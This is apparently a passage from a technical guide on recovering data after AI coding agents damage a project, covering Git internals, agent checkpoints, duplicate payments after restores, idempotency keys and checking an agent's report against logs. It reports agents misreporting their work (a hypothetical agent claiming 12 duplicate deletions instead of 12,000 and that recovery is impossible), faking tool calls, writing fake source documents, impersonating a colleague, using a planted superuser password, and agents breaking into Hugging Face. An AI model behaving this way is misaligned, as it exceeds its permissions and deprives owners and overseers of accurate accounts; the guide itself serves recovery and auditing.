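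The output of a forced push likewise includes the hash of the commit it replaced. If a colleague made that commit and the agent never downloaded it, it is not in the agent's local repository, but the colleague probably still has it, and the hosting provider may too.

### How long Git keeps unused objects

By default, Git keeps reflog entries for 90 days, or 30 days if the branch no longer leads to the commit. It keeps other unused objects for two weeks. Git deletes expired entries and objects only during a cleanup, which starts automatically when a repository has about 6,700 separately stored objects or more than 50 packs (files that combine many objects). They can last much longer in a small repository.

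A hard reset creates a new reflog entry, which normally protects the old commits for 30 days. By then the commits are more than two weeks old, so the same cleanup can remove both the entry and the commits without waiting another two weeks.

A deleted branch's commits can disappear sooner. The reflog entries that protect them date from when someone last worked on the branch, so if that was two months ago, the first cleanup after the deletion can remove the commits. Files that someone staged with `git add` but never committed have no reflog entry. Their two-week grace period usually starts when Git stores their contents, so the next cleanup after a reset can remove a file staged three weeks earlier.

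Many ordinary Git commands check whether a cleanup is due, so recovery work can trigger one. It is best to copy the whole `.git` folder before starting.

An agent can also skip the waiting periods. *Maintenance and Data Recovery* explains how to remove a large file from a project's history by rewriting the commits, deleting the reflog and running `git prune --expire now`. Agents may follow similar instructions to remove a leaked password. If the transcript shows these commands, other copies of the repository are a better place to look.

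### Ten files after a reset and a clean

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing build. The agent decides to start from a clean folder and runs two commands:

```sh
git reset --hard HEAD~1
git clean -fdx
```

`git reset --hard HEAD~1` moves the branch back one commit and discards all uncommitted changes to tracked files. `git clean` deletes files that Git does not track. Its `-d` option includes untracked folders, and `-x` includes files that Git is configured to ignore.

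| File | Before the commands | What Git can recover |
|---|---|---|
| `app.py` | Committed long ago, unchanged | Still in place |
| `invoice.py` | Added in the last commit | Whole file, through the reflog |
| `prices.csv` | Edited and staged | Whole file, from a blob |
| `refunds.py` | New and staged, never committed | Whole file, from a blob |
| `checkout.py` | Edited and staged, then edited again | Staged version only |
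| `cart.py` | Edited, never staged | Last committed version only |
| `notes.md` | Never added to Git | Nothing |
| `.env` | Ignored, contains passwords | Nothing |
| `uploads/logo.png` | Ignored, uploaded by a customer | Nothing |
| `dev.sqlite3` | Ignored, a local database | Nothing |

The first four files are intact or fully recoverable, the next two have lost their latest edits, and Git has no copy of the last four.

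People may not expect the reset to delete `refunds.py`, which had never been committed. In a 2016 thread on Git's mailing list, *Git reset --hard with staged changes*, a participant named Dale concluded from Git's behaviour that Git treats a file as tracked if it is in the commit or staged. A hard reset can also destroy files that Git never stored, because it deletes any untracked file that is in the way of a tracked one.

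After copying `.git`, the developer can recover what Git has with two commands:

```sh
git branch rescue HEAD@{1}
git fsck --lost-found
```

The first makes the last commit available again, including `invoice.py`. The second writes the contents of the dangling blobs to `.git/lost-found/other`. There should be at least three, from `prices.csv`, `refunds.py` and `checkout.py`, and there may be more because Git makes a new blob each time someone stages a changed file. The recovered files have hashes for names, so the developer has to identify them by searching for text they contain.

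`git clean` normally prints what it deletes, so the transcript should list `notes.md`, `.env` and `dev.sqlite3`. It would also list `uploads/`, but not the files inside it. The hard reset prints only the commit it moved to, so its output would not show that `cart.py` had uncommitted changes.

Snapshots and the other sources in the previous section may still contain the missing files, and so may code editors. Visual Studio Code, for example, keeps earlier versions of files saved in it. It stores these versions outside the project folder, and they could include `notes.md` and the latest edits to `cart.py`.

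### How far to trust Git as evidence

Every commit includes an author and a date, but the person or program making the commit can set both:

```sh
git -c user.name="Maria" -c user.email="maria@example.com" \
  commit --date="2026-10-01 09:00" -m "Remove old invoices"
```

Anyone with access to the folder can run this command at any time. Even when no one intends to deceive, an agent usually commits with its owner's settings, so its work appears under the owner's name. Some agents add a line to the commit message to identify themselves, but anyone can add or remove that line.

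The reflog can be tampered with too, since Git has commands to write a false entry, delete a single entry or remove a whole reflog. A reflog that shows no reset is fairly good evidence that no accidental reset happened, but it is weaker evidence if an agent has also been "cleaning up" the repository.

Hashes are stronger evidence of what the files contained, because changing an old commit changes its hash and the hash of every commit built on it. If an e-mail or build log from before the incident includes a commit's hash, the developer can check whether a surviving copy of the history is the same up to that commit. Researchers have created different files with the same SHA-1 hash, which matters for deliberate forgery but has no practical effect on recovering from an accident. Git's developers plan to make the stronger SHA-256 the default for new repositories in version 3.0. SHA-1 was still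 the default in September 2026, according to DeployHQ's *Git 3.0 on the Horizon*.

A hosting provider's push log is better evidence of times and identities than local history, because the provider records the account that made each push and timestamps it with its own clock. GitHub, for example, lists pushes, forced pushes and deleted branches on a repository's activity page. These times can also expose a false commit date. If a commit dated 1 October builds on one that a colleague first made on 5 October, the earlier date must be false.

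Protecting a branch on the server makes its history there more reliable, because the provider rejects forced pushes and attempts to delete the branch. But an agent with an administrator's token could switch the protection off. If the agent pushes with its owner's token, the log shows only the owner's account. The server also has no record of unpushed work.

A local repository's record of the server can also be out of date. When `git status` reports that a branch is up to date with `origin/main`, it has compared the branch only with this local record, which was perhaps last updated days ago. `git ls-remote origin main` gets the branch's current commit directly from the server.

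### What agent checkpoints cover

Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every user prompt, but these checkpoints cover only changes made with the agent's file-editing tools. Anthropic states that they do not track files changed by shell commands, so rewinding does not restore a file deleted with `rm`. They also miss most edits by subagents, which the main agent starts to handle part of a task.

The rule about shell commands has one exception. According to Anthropic's *File checkpointing*, in agents built with its software development kit, a rewind can undo a shell command's changes to a file that the main agent had also changed with an editing tool. The rewind restores the whole file from a saved copy, so it undoes later changes regardless of what made them.

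Claude Code keeps file copies for the latest 100 checkpoints in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved a checkpoint. It skips links to files stored elsewhere and shows a warning with the number of skipped files. Before version 2.1.216, a rewind wrote and deleted through such links, which could change files outside the project.

Cursor's checkpoints are less clearly documented. Cursor described them in July 2025 as local snapshots of the agent's changes, separate from Git and without the user's own edits. That description leaves open whether a file changed by a shell command counts. Users have reported other problems:

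- In *First class support for temporary changes*, a user complains that sometimes only some changes roll back, especially if someone has also edited the files by hand.
- *'Restore Checkpoint' permanently destroys change history*, from August 2025, describes a restore that the user could not undo, although Cursor's message had promised that this was possible.
- A September 2026 thread on the Cursor forum reports a missing restore button even though the checkpoints were still on disk.

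These reports are a good reason to copy the project folder before restoring a checkpoint, although they do not show how common the problems are.

Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that each checkpoint creates a Git commit. After a rollback, the user can move forward to a later checkpoint, at least until someone makes new changes. No checkpoint includes work done since the last one, so it is best to commit that work before rolling back.

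Replit also attaches an AI-generated description to each checkpoint. That description is part of the agent's account, whereas the commit is a record made by the environment. Running `git show --stat <commit-hash>` lists the files changed in that commit.

It is unclear whether a Replit rollback restores ignored files. Replit's documentation says that a checkpoint includes all files, but a Git commit leaves out ignored ones, and Neon describes Replit as loading a Git commit to preview a checkpoint. Replit can also copy everything. Plushcap's *Inside Replit’s Snapshot Engine*, a summary of an article by Replit's Connor Brewster and Luis Héctor Chávez, describes file-system snapshots that let Replit create a separate copy of a project almost instantly. Rollbacks may use these snapshots, and an owner can check whether ignored files come back by creating one, waiting for a checkpoint, deleting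 it and rolling back.

Replit reportedly also keeps an unchangeable copy of the Git history on a remote server, which would help if an agent deleted the local `.git` folder. The page on checkpoints does not mention this copy, so the owner would have to ask Replit support about it.

Other coding agents differ in which shell commands trigger a checkpoint. Cline saves the project to a separate, hidden Git repository after every tool use, including shell commands. The saved copy includes files that the project's own repository does not track. According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and Rollback*, its Hermes agent makes a checkpoint before certain destructive commands, such as `rm`, `mv` and `git clean`. These commands do not include running a Python script that deletes files.

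Tabnine's agent makes no checkpoints for shell commands. It also makes none when the user lets it work without asking for approval, which is when checkpoints would be most useful.

| Agent | When it saves | Changes made by shell commands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | At each prompt | Not covered, except in files its editing tools also changed |
| Cursor | Automatically | Unclear |
| Replit | At milestones | Covered if they are in the Git commit |
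| Cline | After every tool use | Covered |
| Hermes | Before file edits and listed commands | Covered for listed commands |
| Tabnine | Before file edits, if approval is on | Not covered |

A checkpoint that uses Git can still miss files. *How we built checkpointing*, from Conductor, which makes an app for running coding agents, describes two simple designs that failed. Saving a commit under a private name missed uncommitted and untracked files, and `git stash create` could not include untracked files.

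### When a rewind leaves changes behind

Suppose a user of Claude Code sends a prompt at 14:30, in a project with no uncommitted changes. The agent edits `src/parse.py` and `config/shipping.csv` with its editing tool and then runs two shell commands:

```sh
sed -i 's/19.99/0/' config/shipping.csv config/prices.csv
rm docs/contract.pdf uploads/logo.png
```

The user notices a zero in `shipping.csv` and rewinds both the code and the conversation to 14:30. This returns both edited files to their earlier state, restoring the price in `shipping.csv`. `prices.csv` still contains the zero and the two deleted files are still missing, even though the rewind seems to have worked. The rewind also removes the shell commands from the conversation and the agent's context, so if the user asks the agent what else it changed, it may well answer that it changed nothing.

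`git status --short` shows two of the remaining changes:

```text
 M config/prices.csv
 D docs/contract.pdf
```

It does not show `uploads/logo.png`, because Git ignores that folder. Another command lists every file and folder that has changed since the prompt, whether or not Git tracks it:

```sh
find . -path ./.git -prune -o -newerct '2026-10-05 14:30' -print
```

The list includes `uploads` because deleting a file changes the folder that contained it. If a folder appears with no changed files inside, something has probably been deleted from it or moved out. The list also includes `parse.py` and `shipping.csv` because the rewind has just rewritten them.

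If the agent had run only the two shell commands, the rewind menu would not have offered to restore the code. Claude Code shows that option only if it has recorded file edits since the chosen prompt, and a user could easily take its absence to mean that no files had changed.

A user who saves the transcript before rewinding can check which shell commands the agent ran, though the transcript may not show what a script did. If the project already had uncommitted changes when the session began, `git status` would list them together with the agent's. Committing before each session avoids this for tracked files. For files Git doesn't track, the user can save a list of checksums outside the project folder beforehand, and `sha256sum -c` will then report every listed file that has changed or disappeared.

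## What a restore does not undo

Neither an agent checkpoint nor a database restore can recall a payment or an e-mail that has already gone out. Suppose the shop that lost 12,000 orders at 10:15 runs a job that refunds card payments that have no matching order. Before the owner stops all writes at 11:00, the job refunds 40 of the deleted orders and emails those customers that their orders are cancelled. The merge then restores the 40 orders exactly as they were, marked "paid", although the shop no longer has the money. The recovery is therefore unfinished, even though the `orders` table has the right 50,310 rows.

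*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on how agents recover from faults, sorts the effects of an agent's actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. For example, a shop can restore a file that an agent changed in the shop's cloud storage. It can offset a refund by charging the customer again, if the customer agrees, but it cannot unsend an e-mail.

Some effects are in systems that people may not think to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, preprint, November 2026) describes a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for a reply until the run ended. Restoring the agent's files and memory would not change the account's name back.

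### Copies made from the damaged data

Most applications copy data out of the database to speed up searches, page loads or reports. These copies may still reflect the damage after the database has been corrected.

| Copy | Possible problem after the restore | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | Lacks the restored orders | Rebuild it from the database |
| Cache | Still answers "order not found" or, after an in-place restore, shows changes that the database has lost | Clear it |
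| Replica | Follows a merge, but may be ahead of a database restored in place | Rebuild it |
| Reporting database | Imports only recently changed rows, so it skips restored orders with old dates | Reload the whole table |

If the shop switched off the table's triggers during the merge, it may have caused the first problem itself, because one of those triggers may send new orders to the search index. Programs that were running during the restore can also keep old data in memory, so it is best to restart them. The owner should export any copy before clearing or rebuilding it, in case it holds something the database still lacks.

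### The agent's memory

If a rollback also rewinds the agent's memory, as on Replit, the agent may repeat its mistake. If the rollback leaves the memory unchanged, the agent may rely on work that the restore has removed.

The preprint *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a way around both problems. Its system saves the conversation and the files in the agent's working folder at each decision the model makes. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores the files and the conversation, then adds the note.

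The test used 82 engineering tasks and the model GPT-5.4:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Conversation not rewound | 65.9% |
| No note | 51.2% |
| Files not rewound | 43.9% |

Rewinding without a note did worse than not rewinding, presumably because the agent made the same mistakes again. In a separate test that started from 50 failed runs, the full system completed 30% of the tasks, compared with 8% for an agent that continued without rewinding.

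In these tasks, a program reported which requirement the agent had failed, but an agent that has deleted live data may get no such warning. The system restores only the working folder and cannot undo requests to other services. After a restore, the system does not repeat requests made before the chosen checkpoint, but the agent may repeat those made after it unless its note includes them.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, another preprint (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), addresses what such a note should contain. Its method keeps lessons about how the environment behaves and discards claims about its current state, which the rollback may have made false. This raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points. The same rule works for a person briefing an agent after a restore. They would keep "This command empties the database it uses as a shadow" but drop "the `orders` table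 is empty", because the restore has made it false.

### One payment, two reference numbers

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), also a preprint, explains how a restore can cause a second payment. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number, which the bank uses to recognise repeated requests, and the transfer goes through. The agent then asks another service to confirm the receipt, gets a malformed reply and crashes. The agent's framework restores a checkpoint from just before the transfer, and the agent tries again with a new reference number, so the bank treats the request as new and sends another $500.

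| Moment | Agent's memory | Bank's record |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | No payment | No payment |
| First transfer | $500 under 7f3a | $500 under 7f3a |
| Crash and restore | No payment | $500 under 7f3a |
| Second transfer | $500 under c91e | $500 under 7f3a and $500 under c91e |

Bob now has $1,000. The bank had no reason to reject the second request, because its reference was new. The agent's memory contains only one payment, so its report will probably mention only one.

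An ordinary program that generated a random reference after the checkpoint would make the same mistake. Programmers usually avoid this by saving the reference somewhere safe or calculating it from the order. Zheng and colleagues argue that this is harder with an agent because a language model may write the request differently each time, even at settings meant to remove randomness.

In a test with Claude Code, the model Qwen3-32B and simulated services, all 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate, and none of the 10 without a checkpoint did. The checkpoint was always just before the irreversible action, so the experiment shows that restores can cause duplicates but not how often they do in practice.

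The paper also lists at least 45 reported problems across 12 agent frameworks. In LangGraph, tools ran again when a paused task resumed. CrewAI ran whole teams of agents twice and resent e-mails, and retries in n8n charged customers repeatedly. None of the 12 frameworks ensures that a tool call takes effect exactly once. Not every report involves a restore. Claude Code users, for example, reported a tool running again after they had approved it.

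### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a label that a client sends with a request so that the server can recognise a repeat. The server carries out the first request with a given key and returns the saved result for any repeats. In Bob's case, the key has to be the same after the restore. Ordinary code can ensure this by building the key from a stored payment number, instead of having the model generate one.

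The preprint *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how much keys help. It reports 25,930 runs in which nine models used simulated services that sometimes lost replies or processed requests late or twice. A program counted duplicates from a ledger of what the services had actually done.

When a request had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the strongest models usually checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, they found no sign of it when they checked, and duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Offering idempotency keys for every write that needed one cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

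Agents that checked a service's listing before retrying a request whose reply was lost made duplicates in 13.4% of cases when the listing lagged behind, compared with 0.8% when it was up to date. A search index could mislead an agent in the same way if nobody has rebuilt it after a restore.

Idempotency keys prevent duplicate requests from taking effect only if the server supports them. Sah and colleagues ran 12 workflows with two small Llama models and withheld the reply to a request that had succeeded. Simple retrying caused duplicates in 53% of trials. Adding keys lowered this only to 45%, because just three of the 12 services supported them, though those three had no duplicates.

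An in-place restore that sets the order sequence back makes the shop reuse old order numbers. If the shop builds its idempotency keys from those numbers, the payment provider either rejects the new charge or returns the result of the old one, and the new customer doesn't pay. To prevent this, the shop has to move the sequence past the highest order number in the provider's records before it reopens. Providers also delete old keys, some after about a day, so they may treat a retry after a long recovery as a new request.

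### Compensating actions and outboxes

A compensating action offsets an earlier one without erasing it, as a refund offsets a charge. Li still counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate. A compensating action can also fail or run twice, so it needs its own idempotency key.

Restoring an agent's local files does not undo its changes to a remote database, so a restored local report can contradict a database that still contains those changes. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026, preprint) describes a system that reverses both together. When an agent changes a remote database through the system, the system saves the old row values in the same transaction. A rollback writes them back and also restores the agent's local files and running programs. The system added 1% to 3% to the completion time of administration tasks. It needs a suitable undo operation for each service.

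An outbox delays the action instead. The application saves each outgoing e-mail or payment request in a table, in the same transaction as the change that caused it. A separate program sends it after the commit. If the transaction rolls back, the saved message is removed too and never sent. A deliberate delay also leaves time to cancel. If the shop had held its automatic refunds for an hour, it could have stopped all 40.

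An in-place restore also returns the outbox to its earlier state. Messages that were waiting at 10:15:07 and went out seconds later are now waiting again, and the program will send them a second time. It is best to keep the program stopped until someone has compared the outbox with the provider's delivery log.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026, preprint) applies the same idea to agents. The system makes reversible changes in a separate copy and holds outgoing actions in an outbox until it has checked them.

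### What research systems can roll back

Wang, Wen and colleagues compare eight preprints on recovery for agents. One, *Safe to Resume?*, is a security study that found five ways in which checkpoints and rollbacks can fail, including a double payment. The other seven propose methods:

| Method | Approach | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| ACRFence | Logs irreversible actions and returns the old result if the agent repeats one | Knowing which actions are irreversible |
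| AgentRewind | Restores files and conversation together | An environment that it can save |
| Planarian | Restores local state and runs compensating actions | Compensating actions that exist and succeed |
| Cordon | Holds outgoing actions until it has checked them | Good rules for the check |
| REVISE | Redoes only the work that a change has made invalid | A record of which steps depend on which |
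| Execution edits | Decides whether a restore is safe | A complete record of the run |
| Authority at commit time | Rejects outdated requests and sends the rest through an outbox | A central service that approves them |

None of them removes the need to reconcile effects that have already reached other services. The comparison also lists ACRFence as having a prototype, but Zheng and colleagues write that their evaluation does not yet include an implementation.

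The November study also examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 35 of them, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and the agent would have repeated it after the restore. A language model made these judgments, and nobody has checked a sample of them. In 92 of the runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study can't show how often a restore would leave external damage behind.

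In the preprint survey *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. They found much more research on storing and retrieving that information than on governing or recovering it, and they call rollback "the rarest capability". They say their collection maps the field but does not include every work, and AgentRewind and Planarian appeared after the survey.

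### Deciding that the recovery is complete

The shop can first check that the row count is 50,310. It then needs a record that neither the agent nor the restore could have changed, such as the payment provider's list of charges and refunds.

After a restore, the shop has to match individual payments against the payment provider's records, because errors can cancel out in the totals. Suppose one $80 order has been refunded but is still marked as paid in the database, and the shop has charged another customer $80 twice. The database and the provider would both show $160 in payments after refunds. The shop should also look for pairs of charges with the same customer, amount and day, since duplicates made after a restore can have different references.

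A referential check looks for rows that point to something missing. PostgreSQL does this only for declared foreign keys, so the shop has to check any other references itself. If the shop has a `payments` table, this query counts payments whose order no longer exists:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM payments p
LEFT JOIN orders o ON o.id = p.order_id
WHERE p.order_id IS NOT NULL AND o.id IS NULL;
```

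The result should be 0, unless the shop deliberately deletes some orders and keeps their payments.

An application can also work normally with the wrong data. In one of the AgentRewind tests, an agent that could not rewind overwrote six deliberately damaged image files with valid ones. It later made new damaged files, which the image software correctly rejected, but their contents did not match the originals. Comparing the files' checksums with those of a backup catches this kind of error.

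Next, the shop makes a new full backup, restores it on a second machine and repeats the checks there. It should keep the old backup and log files until this trial restore has worked.

Finally, someone writes down the effects that the shop cannot reverse or can only partly offset:

| Effect | Number | Response | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds of valid orders | 40 | Ask the customers to pay again | Some may refuse |
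| E-mails announcing a cancellation | 40 | Send a correction | Some customers may have bought elsewhere |
| Customers who could not find their order | Unknown | Put a notice on the website | Some may have ordered twice |

Each entry needs a person responsible for it. If a customer refuses to pay again, that person has to decide whether the shop cancels the order or delivers it at a loss.

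## Checking the agent's account against the records

The shop has its orders back, but it still has to check how much of the agent's account is true, because people use that account to decide where to look for further damage. Suppose the agent ended its task that morning with this message: "I removed 12 duplicate orders at about 10:15, changed nothing else, and the rows cannot be restored." An owner who believed it would have accepted the loss of 12 orders without opening the backup.

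### Splitting the report into claims

The message combines several claims, and some can be true while others are false. The owner can check them in four steps:

1. Copy the report word for word, along with anything the agent said earlier. Accounts can change, as in the Replit case.
2. Split it into claims about the action, its scope, its time, its cause, the present state of the data and the chances of recovery. Include claims that the report only implies.
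3. For each claim, name a record that would look different if the claim were false. Doing this before opening any records makes it harder to settle for one that happens to agree.
4. Check the record and mark the claim as confirmed, contradicted or not testable.

A record can contradict a claim only if it covers the same data at the same time. Yang and colleagues separate unsupported claims, which may still be true, from claims that the records contradict. If a claim can't be tested, it is worth noting which record is missing, because someone may find that record later.

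When the owner asks for a reason, the agent adds that it wanted to speed up the checkout page. The checks might then give these results:

| Claim | Record that could refute it | Finding | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted orders | Transcript and server log | The same DELETE in both | Confirmed |
| It deleted 12 | Write-ahead log | 12,000 deletions | Contradicted |
| They were duplicates | Restored rows | 12 were, 11,988 were not | Contradicted |
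| This happened at about 10:15 | COMMIT record | 10:15:07 UTC | Confirmed |
| Only 12 orders are missing now (implied) | Live row count | 38,310 rows instead of 50,298 | Contradicted |
| The agent changed no other table | Database copies from before and after the session | Only customers' changes | Confirmed |
| It changed no files | Snapshots or a file audit log | The shop had neither | Not testable |
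| Nobody can restore the rows | Trial restore | All 12,000 orders are in the copy | Contradicted |
| The agent wanted to speed up checkout | None | None | Not testable |

The agent had probably seen the right number, because PostgreSQL returns `DELETE 12000` after a command that deletes 12,000 rows. But that count leaves out any rows that a trigger or a cascading foreign key deletes. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a study of how to validate agents' changes, includes tests in which triggers altered the database while the submitted SQL stayed the same.

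The live row count disproves the agent's figure without any log. If the agent had removed 12 of 50,000 orders and customers had then placed 310, the table would have had 50,298 rows at 11:00. Otherwise accurate reports can also contain wrong numbers. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, but the folder contained only 10. The agent also had to correct the total in a project file.

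To test the word "duplicate", the shop first has to define it. It could count two orders as duplicates if the same customer placed them within five minutes, for the same product and amount. From the restored copy, the shop has lists of the 12,000 deleted orders and the 38,000 that survived the transaction. This query counts the deleted orders with a surviving match:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM deleted_orders d
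WHERE EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM surviving_orders s
  WHERE s.customer_id = d.customer_id
    AND s.product_id = d.product_id
    AND s.total = d.total
    AND s.created_at BETWEEN d.created_at - interval '5 minutes'
                         AND d.created_at + interval '5 minutes');
```

If the query returns 12, the agent may have counted the duplicates correctly and then deleted orders with a condition that was too broad. The transcript would then show both commands. The query compares deleted orders only with surviving ones because an agent that deletes both copies of an order has removed the purchase itself, not just a duplicate. The 12 matches should still be checked against the payment records, since a customer may have meant to buy two lamps.

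The agent's claim that it "changed nothing else" is literally false, because another 11,988 orders disappeared. A more useful question is whether it changed anything outside the `orders` table. The log shows no such changes in transaction 81204, but the agent could have run other transactions. The shop therefore compares copies of the database from just before and just after the agent's session, and uses the website's log to find a source for every difference. This comparison misses anything the agent changed and then changed back.

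One successful restore is enough to contradict the claim that recovery was impossible. A failed restore would have been much weaker evidence for that claim, because it would have ruled out only the copy someone tried.

No record can show whether the agent's stated motive was its real one. Performance logs could show that checkout was slow, but not that the agent deleted orders for that reason. The records also can't show whether the agent lied. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) classifies a report that conflicts with the log as factually incorrect, but treats the question of its honesty as inconclusive without evidence of what the agent judged to be true when it wrote the report.

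A model's stored reasoning could provide such evidence if it reflects how the model reached its answer. But Advani found that the reasoning of one model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, tended to consist of arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

A report can contain nothing false and still omit the worst damage. The owner therefore also has to check that each change in the records appears in the report. *LEDGER* (2026) describes a tool that makes this easier by linking an agent's claims to the messages, commands, outputs and files of its session.

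### How much weight a record deserves

*Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence* (Casey, 2002) proposes a certainty scale for evidence from computer networks, from C0 (contradicted by known facts) to C6 (the most certain). A single source without protection against tampering gets C2, "somewhat uncertain". A log with missing entries or signs of tampering gets C1.

For records of an agent's work, protection depends on what the agent had access to:

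| Record | Who could alter or delete it |
|---|---|
| Transcript on a developer's machine | The agent, if it runs under the developer's account |
| PostgreSQL's server log | Anyone who controls the server |
| Write-ahead log | Anyone who controls the server, including a database superuser, who can run programs there |
| Log archive | Anyone with write access to its storage |
| Payment provider's list of charges | The provider |

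Agents have tampered with transcripts. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, a research organisation, examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96. The agents had expected the evaluation's scorer to read their transcripts. A harness can reduce this risk by sending each transcript entry to another machine immediately after writing it.

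Append-only storage lets users add entries but not change or delete old ones, usually until a set date. Amazon's S3 storage service, for example, has a compliance mode in which even the account's owner cannot delete a locked file early. This protects entries only after they arrive, and it doesn't check whether they are true. An agent that controls the server could alter an entry before it is sent or stop the program that sends it.

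Some logs also store a hash of the previous entry in each new one, so if an old entry is changed, it no longer matches the hash in the next entry. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate the hashes, so it is best to keep the latest hash somewhere else.

Two records are independent if a single fault or a single person could not have falsified both. An archived copy of the write-ahead log can show that nobody has edited the original since the copy was made, but a change that PostgreSQL never logged will be missing from both. The payment provider makes its own list of charges, so a match between that list and the `orders` table is stronger evidence.

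Agents sometimes create documents that seem to support their claims. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave agents tasks with broken tools or missing sources. In the most severe cases, agents wrote the missing document themselves, saved it under the requested name and used it as if they had downloaded it. If an agent cites a file as proof of a backup, the owner should find out which program created that file.

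Clocks can also disagree. Casey measured the clocks of 355 computers on a university network and found four that were more than six years slow. Most servers now set their clocks automatically, but a small difference can still reverse the apparent order of two events, which matters when an argument depends on a 72-second gap, as Wisp's did. An investigator can measure the difference using an event that appears in both records. If the transcript has a harmless query at 10:02:14 and the server log has the same query at 10:02:11, the transcript's clock was about three seconds ahead of the server's.

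It also matters who could set the clock. Casey describes a 1995 murder case in which the suspect's alibi depended on a time stored in a network device. The device had no clock of its own and got the time from a computer that the suspect controlled. Investigators had not collected that computer, so nobody could determine whether he had faked the time.

### Who acted under a shared password

If the shop's website, an employee called Maria and the agent all log in to the database as `shop_app`, the server log shows the same name for all three. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that services often log an agent's requests exactly as they log its user's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists shared credentials among the reasons organisations cannot trace an agent to an accountable person.

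The shop may still be able to tell the website, Maria and the agent apart if its log includes client addresses and process numbers. The website connects from the web server, so it has a different address from the other two. Maria and the agent both connect from her laptop, but over separate connections with different process numbers. If one connection ran the ten queries in the agent's transcript, in the same order and with the same pauses, it almost certainly belonged to the agent. Matching only the time of a single DELETE would be much weaker evidence.

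Giving each agent its own database role makes future checks easier, but a role name only shows which credential a connection used. Kaya and colleagues planted a superuser's password in an application table during their database tests, and in 24 of 4,032 trials, agents with restricted accounts read the password and used it. A server log of those connections would show the superuser's role name instead of the agent's.

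A delegated credential is better because it identifies both the user and the agent. In a JSON Web Token, a common format for credentials, the `act` field can name the agent acting for the user. This helps only if the service logs both names.

Tracing an agent across companies is harder still. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) notes that the victim of an attack sees the accounts and network traffic involved, but the evidence of who ran the agent is usually elsewhere. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the attacking agents did, but nothing in their traffic identified OpenAI. The two companies connected the attack to OpenAI only when their separate investigations converged.

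### What a missing log entry shows

The deletion may have happened even if the shop's statement log has no DELETE at 10:15. A missing entry is evidence against a deletion only to the extent that the log would have recorded one. If the log records 99% of deletions, a missing entry is 100 times as likely when there was no deletion as when there was one. If logging was off, the entry would be missing either way, so its absence isn't evidence.

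Casey (2025), in *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing*, recommends weighing the lack of findings against competing explanations. For a gap in a statement log, these could include:

| Explanation | What else the owner should find |
|---|---|
| Statement logging was off | No statements on earlier days either |
| The server removed old files | Everything before a certain date is missing |
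| The disk was full | Other logs on the same disk stop at the same time |
| Someone deleted entries | Entries on both sides of the gap survive, and other logs continue |

Even if log entries were deliberately deleted, their absence doesn't show who deleted them or what they contained. A superuser can also turn off statement logging for a single connection. If the server was logging every statement until then, the command that turned logging off should be the last statement logged from that connection.

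### When the records are wrong

Records can be incomplete or misread, just as an agent's account can be wrong. SWGDE's *Establishing Confidence in Digital and Multimedia Evidence Forensic Results*, guidance from a working group of forensic examiners, notes that missing data can lead a forensic tool to connect pieces that don't belong together, and that an examiner can misunderstand accurate output.

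Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich ran into the second problem when they had a language model compare agents' claims with logs. In a sample of 99 claims, the model labeled 66 as supported, but a check by hand found support for only 36. They therefore drew no conclusion about how many of the agents' claims were false.

They could discover this mistake because they still had the logs to reread. The shop can't check an agent's account this way, because asking the agent again only produces another account. It can also compare records, as it did when it checked the live row count against the backup and the write-ahead log. These checks are weaker when only one record survives, or when everyone who reads it makes the same mistake.

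Software can do some of the reading. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses the model GPT-6 Astra and a list of common reporting errors to compare each claim with the transcript. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, compared with 60% when they simply asked the same model to look for such claims. About one in 11 of the detector's alarms was false. For example, it flagged the claim that an installation command had created its usual file, because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards.

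### How often agents' reports match the actual state

Researchers have graded agents by the final state of a database since at least 2024. In *τ-bench* (2024), a language model plays a customer, and the agent handles the customer's requests by changing an airline's or a shop's database. The score for a task is:

r = r_action × r_output

Each factor is either 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the final database is identical to the expected one, and the second is 1 only if the agent's replies contain all the required information. An agent that reports a refund it never made therefore scores 0.

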